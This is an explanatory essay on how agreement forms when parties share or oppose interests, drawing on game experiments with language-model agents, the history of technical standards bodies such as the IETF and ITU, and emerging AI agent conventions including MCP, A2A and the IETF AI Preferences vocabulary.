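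Two agents may not need to share a model to cooperate if they have evidence that they choose alike. Za, Panos and Čuhel analysed more than 200,000 decisions by seven frontier models in *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents*. When the other player's choices correlated with its own, a model cooperated as much with a stranger as with a copy of itself. The cooperation that had looked like self-recognition came from an inference that the other player would act the same way.

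Two companies can agree on a date format more easily when their agents run on the same model. Companies with different models can make up for this by writing the format down, because neither has a reason to object.

### Conventions in groups of language models

Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli studied larger groups in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2024). Their agents played the naming game described in *Unmasking conversational bias in AI multiagent systems*. In each round, two randomly selected agents each choose a word from a short list without seeing the other's choice. They get a reward if the words match and a penalty if they don't. Through repeated pairings, the whole group settled on one word.

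The naming game is pure coordination because a match earns the same reward whichever word produces it. It is the date game with more players and more options. *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus* (2026) also classifies its version as pure coordination. In that version, 16 agents on a network each try to match three neighbours by choosing among ten letters. Other versions are pure coordination too, even when their descriptions suggest a contest. The two "competing" conventions in *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (2026) compete only in the sense that a group can settle on either. The agents earn a reward for matching in pairs and nothing extra for agreement across the group.

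An agent may tend to say one word more often than another before interacting with other agents. Ashery and her co-authors found that a group could still settle on a word its members were individually unlikely to choose, which they called collective bias. An agent's initial tendency can affect which convention the group adopts, but it is not a private benefit, because the agent loses nothing when the group adopts a different word.

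*Microscopic dynamics of consensus formation in multi-agent LLM Naming Games* (2026) concludes from several such studies that groups of language models reach consensus and that the result also depends on the underlying model. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) compared twelve models and found two in which no convention formed. The others all converged faster than the classical naming game, a simple mathematical model that takes a median of 2,076 interactions. The fastest was 28 times as fast, which implies about 74 interactions, and the slowest was twice as fast.

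The same study tested whether a stubborn minority could overturn a convention. In one run, all 24 agents used the same word until six committed agents began to insist on another. The whole group had switched after 162 interactions. Among people, the minority needed is between 21% and 25%. Of the seven models for which the researchers could estimate a figure, two switched at 20% and five needed 30% or more. Two other models did not switch at any minority size the researchers tried.

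A developer that runs a fifth or a third of the agents in a market might therefore be able to change a shared format just by refusing to use the old one. But the other agents in the experiment had no reason to resist, since the new word was as good for them as the old one. Researchers could test a distributive conflict by rewarding half the group more for one word and the other half more for the other word, as in the experiment with blue and yellow in Madrid and Utrecht.

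### GPT-4 and taking turns

GPT-4, now several generations old, is the best-documented case of a language model with preferences opposed to those of its partner. In *Playing repeated games with large language models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025) had it play ten rounds of the battle of the sexes, with payoffs of 10 and 7 for a match. The prompt included these payoffs and the history of play, and the model answered with a single letter.

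People often solve this game by taking turns, so the researchers wrote a simple program that alternated between the two options, starting with GPT-4's favourite. GPT-4 chose its favourite in every round, so it matched the program only half the time and earned 50 points over ten rounds. Even a purely selfish player would have done better to follow the pattern, which would have earned 85 points.

The result held when the researchers changed the labels, the order of the options, the units of payment and the story around the game. When they gradually altered the payoffs, GPT-4 still did not alternate, but kept choosing whichever option now gave it the higher payoff.

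GPT-4 could predict the pattern in the other player's moves. When Akata and colleagues also asked it for the other player's next move, its predictions were correct from the fifth round on. They were correct from the third round when it observed a game between two other players. The researchers then asked GPT-4 to predict the other player's move before making its own, and it began to alternate in the fifth round.

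The prompt also helped with human partners. In an experiment with 195 people, those who played against the prompted version coordinated more often and earned more than those who played against the ordinary one. In the prisoner's dilemma, the prompt slightly increased mutual cooperation but did not significantly change people's scores.

The ordinary version had to answer with one letter, which left it no room to reason before choosing, so some of its persistence may have come from this format. Newer models often reason at length by default, so the predict-first prompt may help them less. The experiment also gave GPT-4 a partner that was already offering a fair arrangement, whereas two agents that both insist on their own preference would first need to find one.

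### Messages between agents

Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2025), in *Strategic Communication and Language Bias in Multi-Agent LLM Coordination*, tested whether talking helps agents coordinate. They used GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, with the same payoffs of 10 and 7. Each model played against a copy of itself in English, Arabic and Vietnamese. The researchers told each agent to be either cooperative or selfish, and in half the conditions the agents exchanged messages before every choice.

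Without messages, pairs of GPT-4o agents went from almost complete mismatch to moderate coordination over ten rounds. With messages, they improved only slightly and coordinated less overall. Llama 4 Maverick improved modestly without messages and got slightly worse with them. In Vietnamese, Llama's combined rewards were as high or higher with messages than without, but in English and Arabic they were often slightly lower. The confidence intervals were wide and each configuration had only ten runs, so the safest reading is that messages did not reliably help.

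Messages worked far better for people in the experiment by Cooper and co-authors, but only one player could send them. In Buscemi and colleagues' game, both agents sent messages, and each had a reason to argue for its own option. That could explain the difference, but Buscemi's team mainly analysed the length and vocabulary of the messages, which isn't enough to tell whether the agents made competing demands.

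The early mismatches between copies of GPT-4o also suggest why a shared model helps less when interests conflict. Suppose both copies insist on their own favourite with probability *s*. They match only if exactly one insists, so the chance of a match is

2*s*(1 − *s*),

which is never more than one half. If *s* is 0.9, it is 18%. Two agents that reason alike will both write the day first, but they will also both insist on their own checkout procedure, or both give way. To do better, they need something that treats them differently, such as a rule that the buyer's procedure applies.

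### Dividing discs with people

In the Bargaining Table game, distance provides such a rule. Two players occupy squares on a nine-by-nine board scattered with discs of different values. Without communicating, each player assigns every disc to one of the two players. If both assign a disc to the same player, that player gets its value; otherwise, both lose 20% of its value. The disc experiments with people had already shown that assigning each disc to the nearer player works well when the resulting shares are about equal.

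Aharon and colleagues paired GPT-oss with the recorded choices of university students. The table compares the combined payoffs with those of two simple programs, one that gives each disc to the nearer player and one that claims every disc. Each row has one figure for each side of the board.

| Players | Combined payoff |
|---|---|
| Two students | 51.5 |
| GPT-oss and a student | 60.8 or 61.3 |
| Nearest-player program and a student | 65.6 or 75.7 |
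| Claim-everything program and a student | 26.4 or 29.6 |
| Two claim-everything programs | −41.6 |

GPT-oss behaved most like the nearest-player program, and pairs that included it did better than pairs of students. Students also scored higher with the larger model, averaging 32.0 points when paired with the 120-billion-parameter version and 18.8 with the 20-billion-parameter one. More reasoning again made little difference.

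This is encouraging evidence about language models in a game with some distributive conflict, but both players in each pair could use the same simple rule. The model also played against choices students had already made, which could not change in response to its own. Aharon and colleagues did not pair models from rival developers in this game, so their finding about model families applies only to the questions where interests coincided.

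### A pooled score for 25 models

Models from different developers did play each other in a much larger set of tests. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models from seven developers in 38 games. Sixteen of them, mostly cheaper models, played each other in every combination. The other nine, the developers' more advanced models, played only against fixed programs.

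The models looked fairly similar on coordination, with scores from 0.62 to 0.85. In games such as the prisoner's dilemma, where a player can gain by cheating, cooperation varied far more, from 1.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. These results don't necessarily mean that coordination is solved and only cheating needs attention.

But the coordination score pools six games, only two of which are versions of the battle of the sexes. Two are stag hunts, where the players agree on which match is better. One is a focal-point game. The sixth is matching pennies, in which one player wins by matching and the other by not matching, so they match only half the time when both play well.

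Affonso gives no separate score for the battle of the sexes, although the published data include every round. A rough calculation shows how much the average could hide. Suppose the six games count equally and a model always matches in the stag hunts and the focal-point game, and half the time in matching pennies. If *x* is its match rate in the battle of the sexes, its overall score is

(3 + 0.5 + 2*x*) / 6.

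A score of 0.62 then implies that *x* is 0.11, and a score of 0.85 implies that *x* is 0.80. Models with similar pooled scores could differ greatly in how well they handle a distributive conflict.

The fixed opponents make the advanced models' scores harder to interpret. In the battle of the sexes, one program always chose the first option, another always chose the second, and a third alternated. A model that always chose its favourite would match these programs in 100%, 0% and 50% of rounds, for an average of 50%. A model that adapted quickly could match all three nearly all the time. Neither score would show what happens when two adaptable models each wait for the other to give way.

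Another of Affonso's games, chicken, suggests that two cautious models could fail to settle who goes first because both give way. In chicken, two drivers head towards each other, and each would like the other to swerve. Twenty of the 25 models took the risky option, driving straight, less than 9% of the time. If two such models chose independently, exactly one would swerve in less than 17% of rounds, and both would swerve in nearly all the others. People failed in much the same way when only ten cents were at stake, whereas GPT-4 failed with the alternating program by refusing to give way.

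In the bargaining games, the models' average demands against each other ranged from 32% to 51% of the total. If two players divide 100 tokens and get what they ask for only when their requests total 100 or less, two requests for 32 leave 36 tokens unclaimed, and two requests for 51 leave both players with nothing. An equal split is an obvious focal point in this game, but two companies choosing between whole checkout procedures may not have one.

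### Payoffs in a prompt and a developer's stake

In the games with a conflict of interest, researchers told the language models what each outcome was worth. A model that gets 7 points instead of 10 does not lose customers or have to pay for new software. These experiments therefore measure how models respond to a conflict described to them, but they cannot measure how much a developer gains from having its own convention win, or whether the developer would accept a fair compromise that its agent had worked out.

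A developer's interests reach its agent through training and instructions, and the experiments provide evidence about instructions. In the Bargaining Table game, Aharon and colleagues told some agents to maximise their own payoff. This lowered the larger GPT-oss model's own average from 28.5 to 27.3 points and the smaller model's from 28.5 to 25.3. An instruction to maximise the joint payoff raised the averages from 28.5 to 29.1 for the larger model and 29.9 for the smaller one. In Buscemi and colleagues' battle of the sexes, pairs with selfish personalities also earned less in total. A developer that tells its agent to put the company first might therefore hurt the company, at least when the other side can refuse.

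That doesn't make generosity the best policy for every developer. GPT-oss played against students' previously recorded choices, so the students couldn't learn that it was willing to share and respond by demanding more. In Stastny and colleagues' experiments, rigid agents took advantage of flexible ones. A developer that knows its rivals' agents are flexible still has a reason to make its own agent rigid.

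Developers, unlike the players in a ten-round game, can also change their agents between encounters. This can fix a failure, but it can also break an arrangement that depends on how a particular model behaves. Affonso found that cooperation among OpenAI's smaller models fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano, while among Google's Flash models it rose from 8.3% to 56.8%. These figures come from games in which players can gain by cheating, so models' behaviour in the battle of the sexes may not have changed as much. They still give a hotel chain reason to get the checkout rule in writing, even if the travel company's current agent always gives way.

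## The record of earlier technical standards

In the history of technical standards, unlike in most of the experiments, the parties had a lot of their own money or national interest at stake. But no experimenter set their payoffs, so researchers have to infer them from what the parties did. Researchers also disagree about how much the outcomes depended on power.

### Power in global communications

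The political scientist Stephen Krasner compared four areas of international communications in *Global Communications and National Power* (1991) to explain why states had regimes in some areas but not in others. A regime is a shared set of principles, norms, rules and decision-making procedures.

| Area | Did a regime form? | Conflict between states |
|---|---|---|
| Radio and television broadcasting | No | States disagreed about basic principles, and stronger states did as they pleased |
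| Remote sensing (observing the earth from satellites) | No | As for broadcasting |
| Allocation of the radio spectrum | Yes | Little before the 1970s, more afterwards |
| Telecommunications | Yes | Little before the 1980s, more afterwards |

A state with a strong transmitter can broadcast into a neighbour's territory without the neighbour's help, and a state with a satellite can photograph that territory. Such a state may prefer no rule to one that restrains it, in which case its *B* is above its *C* in Farrell and Simcoe's notation. But even a powerful state gains from shared rules on radio frequencies and international telephone calls, because two stations on the same frequency interfere with each other and a call needs working equipment in both countries.

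In Krasner's account, the early spectrum and telecommunications regimes caused little trouble because they solved pure coordination problems. New technologies then gave some states new interests and new bargaining power. States still agreed on which outcomes to avoid but now disagreed about which they preferred, and the regimes changed to suit the states that had gained power.

Krasner argues that the main dispute in communications was over which point to choose on the Pareto frontier, the set of all Pareto-optimal outcomes, and that power decided the choice. Economists who study regimes usually ask how states can reach the frontier, for instance by sharing information or monitoring each other. Krasner still thinks institutions were useful, because without them every party would have been worse off.

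A good fallback can provide this power, as the hotel chain's adapter did. Suppose that in the original checkout game the travel company could earn 1 by sending its customers to another hotel chain. If *q* is the chance that the two companies use the travel company's procedure, the Nash product is (1 + *q*)(3 − *q*), which is highest when *q* is 1. The travel company then gets its own procedure every time instead of half the time, though the two companies' payoffs still total 5.

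The political scientist Jack Knight made a similar argument about social rules in general. Henry Farrell recalls in *How the Battle of the Sexes sheds light on the battle* (2024) that Knight used games like this one to argue that power matters more in how such rules emerge than most economists think.

Krasner's comparison is good evidence that coordination is easier when nobody cares which outcome is chosen. It is weaker evidence that power determined the outcome, because new technologies changed states' interests and capabilities at the same time. The claim about power also explains little unless we can measure power independently of the outcome, for example by a country's share of the world's satellites.

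### When payments can replace power

In *Coasian Bargaining in World Politics*, Kennard, Krainin and Ramsay disagree with Krasner and other scholars. They argue that power has no effect on which policy states adopt if the states can pay each other. The idea comes from the economist Ronald Coase, who argued that parties who can bargain freely will reach an efficient result regardless of who starts with the legal rights.

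Suppose one country holds a band of radio spectrum and another wants part of it. Giving up *x* blocks lowers the holder's payoff by *x*² and raises the other country's by 8*x* − *x*², for any *x* up to 3. The holder makes a single offer. If the other country refuses, it gets its fallback payoff, and the holder loses 10 through interference.

If the countries cannot pay each other, the holder gives up just enough spectrum to match the other country's fallback. That is one block if the fallback is 7 and three blocks if it is 15. If they can pay each other, the holder gives up spectrum as long as the other country gains more from a little extra (8 − 2*x*) than the holder loses (2*x*), so they settle on two blocks.

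| Other country's fallback | Blocks without payments | Total value | Blocks with payments | Total value | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1 | 6 | 2 | 8 | Other country pays the holder 5 |
| 15 | 3 | 6 | 2 | 8 | Holder pays the other country 3 |

The stronger country gets better terms, but the number of blocks stays the same. Kennard and colleagues show that this also holds when the right to make the offer is shared between the two sides in any proportion. They conclude that the realist view, in which power shapes institutions, is "misguided" where side payments are possible.

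This answers only part of Krasner's argument. Power still decides who pays and how much, and a country that has to pay for its spectrum will think that power made a difference. The result also depends on one policy being worth more in total than the others. In the original checkout game, both procedures are worth 5 in total, so efficiency gives no reason to choose one over the other, and a stronger company could still insist on its own.

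Payments do occur in international politics. In 2008 the World Trade Organization ruled that American cotton subsidies broke trade rules and harmed Brazil's exports. The United States kept the subsidies and agreed to pay Brazil $147 million a year. Kennard and colleagues consider this a perfect illustration of their logic. The case shows that a government will sometimes pay to keep its policy, but not that the policy was efficient, because the deal was only with Brazil and cotton growers in other countries also compete with American exports.

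Kennard and colleagues also work out when payments fail. If the holder doesn't know how good the other country's fallback is, it makes an offer that most countries in that position would accept, and a country with an unusually good fallback refuses. Payments can even make a refusal more likely. Each extra dollar the holder offers costs it a dollar, but giving up a little more spectrum may hurt it much less than it helps the other country. A holder that can't use cash may therefore make a more generous offer.

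The holder may also not know how much the other country wants the spectrum. A country that wants it badly has a reason to hide this so that it can pay less. The holder can offer a choice between a large allocation at a high price and a small one at a low price, but the small one has to be unattractive enough that a country that wants the spectrum badly won't choose it. If this would lose the holder too much revenue, it offers only the large allocation and risks getting no agreement.

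The last difficulty is that power can shift. If one side will soon be much stronger, the other has a reason to force a decision now, unless the rising side compensates it in advance. Payments can deal with a moderate shift. If the shift is larger, the rising side can't raise enough money, so the countries choose a worse policy, and if it is very large, they cannot agree at all. Most of the disputes Krasner studied followed new technologies that shifted power, so payments may have been least useful in the disputes where states needed them most.

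Antitrust law also discourages payments between companies in a standards committee, although Simcoe notes that American policy has loosened somewhat. A 2004 law protects registered standards bodies from triple damages in antitrust suits, and the Justice Department has issued letters allowing members to disclose licensing terms in advance. This makes it easier to bargain over royalties, but a concession is still not as good as a cash payment.

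### Delay at the Internet Engineering Task Force

In Simcoe's model of a committee, designs improve each round and everyone has to agree. In each round, the member with the best design proposes it, along with any concessions.

Suppose a committee has two members. The best design so far would give its sponsor a payoff of 12 and the other member 8, and each expects 9.5 from waiting for another round. They should agree now, because their combined payoff would be 20 instead of 19, but the second member needs another 1.5 to accept.

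- If a concession is worth as much to the member who receives it as it costs the sponsor, the sponsor gives up 1.5 and keeps 10.5. Both accept.
- If half the value is lost on the way, the sponsor has to give up 3 and would keep only 9. It prefers to wait, and the delay is wasteful.
- If there is no private benefit, each gets 10 from the design, and both accept without any concession.

Waste therefore requires both a distributive conflict and costly concessions. If either is missing, the committee waits only as long as the expected improvement in the designs justifies. Farrell and Saloner's war of attrition does not allow such concessions.

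Simcoe tested the model at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which is now also developing a way for websites to state their preferences about AI. Its early members were mostly academic and government researchers, but people from private companies made up about half of the participants in 1993 and more than 80% by 2001. Some of the new disputes had obvious commercial stakes. Microsoft and AOL, for example, were already fighting over instant messaging when both sent proposals to the same committee.

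The data cover 2,601 drafts that committees received between 1993 and 2003 and that their authors revised at least once. Simcoe estimated how much private interest a committee had in its work from the share of organisations on its mailing list with commercial addresses. He called this the "suit-to-beard" ratio.

A simple comparison of committees would be misleading, because the technologies that attract companies may also be harder to design. Simcoe therefore used a second kind of IETF document, which gives background information or describes experiments, as a comparison group. These documents go through the same review as standards, often in the same committee, but the IETF does not endorse them and nobody has to comply with them, so companies have little reason to fight over them. If commercial committees were slow only because of difficult technology or a slow chair, both kinds of document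 should have slowed down.

Standards took longer in committees with more commercial participants, but the other documents did not. In the main estimate of the 2010 draft, each extra percentage point of private-sector participation added 7.8 days to the time for a standard, relative to the comparison group. Participation rose by 30 points, which implies an added 234 days, or about eight months. A standard took 774 days on average.

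| Method | Extra days per percentage point | Extra days for 30 points |
|---|---|---|
| All published documents | 7.8 | 234 |
| Standards and other documents with similar characteristics | 6.8 | 204 |
| The same, comparing documents within each committee | 5.4 | 162 |
| Allowing for authors' choice of document type | 12.3 | 369 |
| Standards only, with no comparison group | 4.2 | 126 |

All five estimates are statistically significant, so the direction of the effect is fairly secure, but its size is less certain. The 7.8 days is the difference between standards, which took about 4.5 days longer per point, and the other documents, which took 3.3 days less. The full eight-month figure therefore assumes that standards would also have become faster if nobody had fought over them. The highest estimate is also the least precise, with a margin of error from about 1 to 24 days.

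The fourth method accounts for authors who met fierce opposition, gave up on a standard and published the same proposal as an informational document, which would put some of the conflict into the comparison group. One proposal for finding names on a local network went through 48 revisions as a standard before its authors did this. Standards use capitalized words such as MUST and SHOULD to state what a product has to do, so Simcoe used the wording of each first draft to estimate what its authors had intended.

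Simcoe's 2008 draft gave a range of 5 to 8 days per point and a total of about seven months. The abstract of the version published in the *American Economic Review* in 2012 also links the slowdown to distributional conflicts but gives no number of days. The 7.8 days and eight months should therefore be cited as figures from the 2010 draft.

The draft's other results fit the model to varying degrees. The effect was strongest for applications and the protocols that carry their data, where companies were inventing new products. It was weaker for the basic routing of data, which the IETF had largely settled before the companies arrived. The companies' patent holdings, a more direct sign of private benefit, had no significant effect once Simcoe used the comparison group, though he considers them a noisy measure.

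Simcoe also found some evidence about concessions. The gap between the two kinds of document was about five months longer when an author came from a university or a non-profit organisation. He suggests that such authors have little to trade, because they usually work on only one or two standards and have no patents to exchange. That is plausible, but the five-month difference fell to three months and was no longer statistically significant when he compared documents within each committee. Academics may also have been less willing to compromise.

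Standards that take longer are not always worse. In earlier drafts, Simcoe found that slower standards received more citations, but he found no such pattern for the other documents. Perhaps longer arguments produced better standards, or perhaps people argued longer about the standards that mattered most. *Learning When to Quit* (Ganglmair, Simcoe and Tarantino, 2025) treats standards development as a process of experimentation, so a long series of revisions may also mean that the drafters are still finding out what will work.

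### A compromise and a stalemate

Some companies that disagree over a standard each sell their own version. In 1997, modem makers began selling two kinds of modem that could receive data over a telephone line at up to 56 kilobits a second. One kind used X2, from U.S. Robotics, and the other used K56flex, from Rockwell and Lucent. Customers could get the full speed only if their Internet provider used the same kind of modem.

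*Coordination versus differentiation in a standards war* (Augereau, Greenstein and Rysman, 2006) found that Internet providers choosing between two incompatible modem technologies, X2 and K56flex, were less likely to adopt the one that more of their competitors had adopted. Suppose a town has 50 customers with each kind of modem, seven providers that support X2 and two that support K56flex. If customers divide evenly among the providers that support their modems, a tenth provider would get about 6 customers by choosing X2 and about 17 by choosing K56flex. Each provider gained by differing from its competitors, although customers would have been better off with one standard.

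Many customers put off buying 56K modems while companies were split between two standards. *Adoption Delay in a Standards War* (Rysman, 2003) describes an equilibrium of this kind. In Rysman's model, consumers buy at once when there is a single standard, which he says matches what happened with 56K modems.

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency that sets telecommunications standards, adopted the single standard, V.90, in 1998. According to Farrell and Simcoe, it combined elements of both technologies. InetDaemon's *v.90, X2 and K56 flex* reports that the manufacturers had planned for this standard even while they were selling competing products.

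The split in the market probably made it easier to reach a compromise at the ITU. A sponsor that expects to win outright has little reason to compromise, but neither side could expect to win while providers kept dividing between them. The compromise was possible partly because engineers could combine the two designs. The checkout companies might be able to combine their procedures too, but day-first and month-first date formats can't be usefully combined.

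In the 1990s, mobile phone companies could choose between two ways of letting many callers share the same radio frequencies. TDMA gives each call a short slot in turn, and CDMA lets the calls overlap but marks each with its own code. Farrell and Simcoe describe the result as a stalemate in which each technology won a significant share of the world market.

The two systems could coexist because the ordinary telephone network connected them, much as an adapter would, so a customer with one kind of phone could still call a customer with the other. Customers did lose the ability to take a phone from one company to another, or to use it in places where only the other system had coverage, but this loss was small compared with being unable to talk to half of all phone users. In the notation used earlier, *B* was close to *C*, so neither side had much reason to give way. The two groups of companies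 later moved to a common standard, LTE, when they replaced their networks.

Modem users also had a fallback, since mismatched modems could still connect at a lower speed. But people bought a new modem for its higher speed, so a mismatch removed most of the new modem's value.

Some standards wars end with a clear winner. Sony promoted its Blu-ray video discs by putting a player in every PlayStation 3, and film studios helped the format defeat its rival, HD DVD. Farrell and Simcoe observe that many of the best-known wars of this kind have been over media formats. Other contests turn out to be unnecessary. Bluetooth was designed for home networks, but Wi-Fi took that market, and Bluetooth came to be used in headsets and keyboards instead.

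The Blu-ray and HD DVD camps each set up an organisation to promote their format. Rival organisations can make a shared standard less likely, but van Wegberg (2003) argues that they also reduce delay within each one, because a member that stalls one committee risks losing the market to a rival committee's standard. A second standards body for agents could therefore help end a deadlock or make it permanent.

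### Inferring payoffs from behaviour

All these studies infer what people wanted from what they did, but the same behaviour can have different causes. The two-member committee described earlier turned down a design worth 12 to its sponsor and 8 to the other member. If each member expected 9.5 from waiting, the refusal was wasteful. If each expected 10.5 because a better design was nearly ready, they were right to refuse and would have done so even without a conflict. Someone who saw only the refusal could not tell which was the case.

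The IETF study comes closest to solving this problem, because it compares documents that went through the same committees but differed in whether anyone had much to gain from them. But it covers one organisation over eleven years, and an email address is only a rough guide to how much a company would gain. Krasner had no such comparison group. The mobile phone companies' failure to agree is even harder to interpret, because they may not have needed a shared standard, or they may have needed one while each waited for the others to move, as in Simcoe and Watson's three-player game.

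Easy agreements are also harder to study than difficult ones. A standards war leaves behind press coverage, patents and lawsuits, while two engineers who agree on a date format may leave no record. The surviving evidence therefore probably makes conflict look more common than it is.

Lawsuits provide some evidence of private benefits. Farrell and Simcoe note that there is little data on what companies charge for patents in standards, but the patents that companies disclose to standards bodies end up in court unusually often. A company that pays for a lawsuit presumably has something to gain, although it may be fighting over the royalty rather than over which standard should have won.

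## Conventions now being set for AI agents

Developers draft many agent conventions on public mailing lists and announce them to attract customers, so even the easy agreements are documented. Four cases from 2025 and 2026 range from nearly pure coordination to a dispute that, for one party, is hardly about coordination. As before, *C* is what a party gets from a shared answer, *B* is what it gets without one, and *D* is the extra it gets when its own answer wins.

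### Message and tool formats

An AI model cannot look up a price in a company's database unless someone connects the two. If ten AI applications each need a separate connection to each of ten databases, developers have to write 100 connectors. With a shared format they need only 20, one for each application and one for each database. Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol (MCP) as such a format in November 2024. OpenAI, Anthropic's closest rival, adopted MCP in March 2025, and Google and Microsoft did so that spring.

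MCP connects an AI application to tools and data. In April 2025, Google announced a second protocol, Agent2Agent (A2A), for agents that deal with other agents. In *Where A2A fits in the open agent ecosystem*, Jones and Blount (2026) give the example of a restaurant manager's agent that must urgently find an ingredient. It uses MCP to check the restaurant's own inventory and A2A to ask suppliers' agents for prices. Each supplier publishes an Agent Card, which lists its agent's skills, the protocol versions it supports and the security it requires. A long order becomes a task with its own identifier, and the supplier's agent can pause the task to suggest a substitute.

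IBM had launched a competing format, the Agent Communication Protocol, a few weeks before A2A. In June 2025 Google handed A2A to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects. In August IBM's team stopped developing its protocol separately and joined A2A. A year later A2A moved to the Agentic AI Foundation, a newer body under the Linux Foundation that already hosted MCP. According to Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home*, the Agentic AI Foundation has grown from fewer than 40 members at its launch in December 2025 to more than 250, including Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Anthropic and OpenAI.

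This case is close to pure coordination. Nobody has to pay a royalty to use either protocol, and the companies behind them make their money from models and cloud computing. IBM gave up its format about five months after launching it, before many customers could have built on it, so switching took little effort compared with the benefit of a shared format. According to A2A Protocol's *A New Chapter for A2A* (2026), developers had to write custom code for every new pairing of agent frameworks before A2A.

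Neutral ownership may also explain the convergence. A company might hesitate to build on a format that a competitor can change at will, and A2A Protocol's announcement presents the foundation as protection against control by a single vendor. But neutral ownership probably does not explain MCP's early success, because Anthropic still owned MCP when OpenAI, Google and Microsoft adopted it. Anthropic gave it to the foundation only in December 2025, about nine months after OpenAI's decision. Neutral ownership may have mattered more for A2A, since IBM joined after Google had given the protocol away.

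Even the A2A case is ambiguous, since a company gives up a protocol most readily when owning it is worth little. That could explain both why Google donated A2A and why IBM accepted it. Neutral ownership probably matters more over time. A developer with hundreds of products built on MCP would find it expensive to leave, and an owner could exploit that by changing the format to suit its own models. The foundation makes this harder, so rivals can more safely keep investing in the protocol.

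An adapter would often be enough. A2A defines tasks and messages separately from how they are transmitted, and version 1.0 offers three ways to transmit them. Translating between the three is fairly easy because a task means the same thing in each. Jones and Blount add that a simple A2A skill could be offered as an MCP tool. That translation would work less well for the restaurant's order, where the supplier may need to reply several times with questions or substitutes.

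The foundation's maintainers still have to settle some conflict over where one protocol should stop and the next begin. A2A also lets an agent require an extension, a set of additional rules that both sides must understand before they can proceed, so two agents that both use A2A can still fail to do business. A2A does not prescribe a central directory of agents. If most buyers came to use one directory, its owner could decide which suppliers appeared first, and companies would have much more at stake than they do in the format of an Agent Card.

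Claims about how widely developers use A2A come mostly from its backers. A2A Protocol counts more than 150 supporting organisations and says that Google, Amazon and Microsoft have built support into their cloud services. These figures are good evidence that no large rival format is left, but they don't measure how often agents from different companies use A2A to work together.

### A vocabulary for AI preferences

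Many websites use a file called robots.txt to ask crawlers (programs that automatically fetch web pages) to leave certain pages alone. In January 2025 the IETF set up a working group, AI Preferences, so that websites could also state what AI companies may do with the pages they fetch. One of the group's documents defines terms for these uses, and another explains how to attach a preference to a page.

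This looks like a labelling task. In the current draft, a newspaper that wants to appear in search results but does not want anyone to train AI models on its articles writes "train-ai=n, search=y". Nobody has much reason to care whether the label is "train-ai" or "ai-training", as long as everyone uses the same one. The group expected to finish quickly. Its official history, the IETF's *AI Preferences (aipref)*, gives August 2025 as the original deadline for both documents. The minutes in the IETF's *AI Preferences* record that participants at a July 2025 meeting wanted something "good enough to be shipped quickly".

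Open Future (2026), a think tank that includes Paul Keller, one of the vocabulary's editors, describes an earlier meeting in London at which two positions on a broad category for AI use proved "irreconcilable". The editors kept the category, and people left with the impression that the group was close to consensus. In September the chairs issued a last call, when a working group asks for final objections, and several participants objected to the whole approach. In slides for a later meeting in Montreal, published by the IETF, the chairs conceded that the strength of the disagreement had not been apparent before and said that the last call had failed.

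Part of the difficulty was that AI is a technique with many uses, including translation and ordinary search, as the IETF's *Enabling Publishers to Express Preferences for AI Crawlers* (2025) explains. Asking programmers not to use it with a page is a little like asking them not to use the Python programming language. The editors therefore proposed categories based on what a company does with a page, but these changed with almost every version, as the table shows.

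| Version | Training | AI answers | Search |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Training or fine-tuning a foundation model, a large model with many uses | "AI Output", meaning anything an AI-based system presents to its users | Links with word-for-word excerpts |
| December 2025 | As in October | No category | As in October |
| August 2026 | Training a model that generates content | No category | Links with excerpts, which a search company may translate but not summarise |
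| September 2026 | Training a generative model, unless it performs only non-generative tasks | "AI Use", meaning input to a generative model that the user did not directly provide | As in August, and permission for search overrides a refusal of the other two uses |

*A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences* (Keller and Thomson, 2025) used the label "train-ai" for training and the letters "y" and "n" for yes and no. Keller and Thomson kept the label and the letters in their drafts of August and September 2026, but changed the definition of training each time. They also kept the rule that the most restrictive statement applies when statements conflict. The same people in the same group settled the labels early and kept reopening the definitions. We would expect this if the labels are a matter of pure coordination and the definitions are not, though the definitions are also harder to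 write.

The length of the process would be weaker evidence. By late November 2026 the group had worked for about 690 days, less than the average of 774 days that an IETF standard took in Simcoe's data from before 2004.

### Who wants which definition

Publishers mostly want to appear in search results without having AI systems answer readers' questions from their articles. EDRLab, which develops digital publishing technology, expects most publishers to allow search. It questions why the AIPREF group spends so much time on that category while setting aside the one EDRLab considers more important, the use of pages as input to AI. According to the IETF's *AIPREF April 2026 Meeting Minutes* (2026), two participants argued that AI systems' lookups were replacing ordinary search traffic and that small publishers were losing visitors. They also worried about answers that misquote or combine their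 sources, such as "Frankenstein recipes".

AI companies want material to train on and pages their systems can consult when answering questions. A narrow definition of training leaves the companies free to do more. In April, participants polled at a meeting strongly favoured a broad definition covering AI models in general, partly because some feared a company could train a model for a permitted purpose and later use it to generate text. By August the definition covered only models that generate content, and in September the editors added an exception for models that perform only non-generative tasks.

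Search companies have an additional interest because they use AI to rank and select pages even when they show only links, and the September draft accommodates this use. If a newspaper refuses training but allows search, a search company may still train a model on the newspaper's articles, provided that it uses the model only for search. The search permission does not cover publishing summaries.

Publishers are in a weak position because they need search engines more than a search engine needs any one publisher. According to IETF minutes from March 2026, participants worried that sites refusing AI training would disappear from search results, and some saw this as an imbalance of power. At another meeting recorded by the IETF, a participant predicted that companies would not index pages they could not use with their preferred technology, rather than maintain an older technology just to respect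 a preference.

Suppose a newspaper earns 10 from readers who arrive through search. AI answers based on its articles would cost it 4, because some readers would no longer visit, and would earn the search company 3. If the newspaper can refuse AI answers and stay in the search results, it refuses and keeps 10. If refusing also removes it from the results, it gets nothing by refusing and 6 by accepting, so it accepts. Separating permission for AI answers from permission for search results is therefore worth 4 to the newspaper and costs the search company 3.

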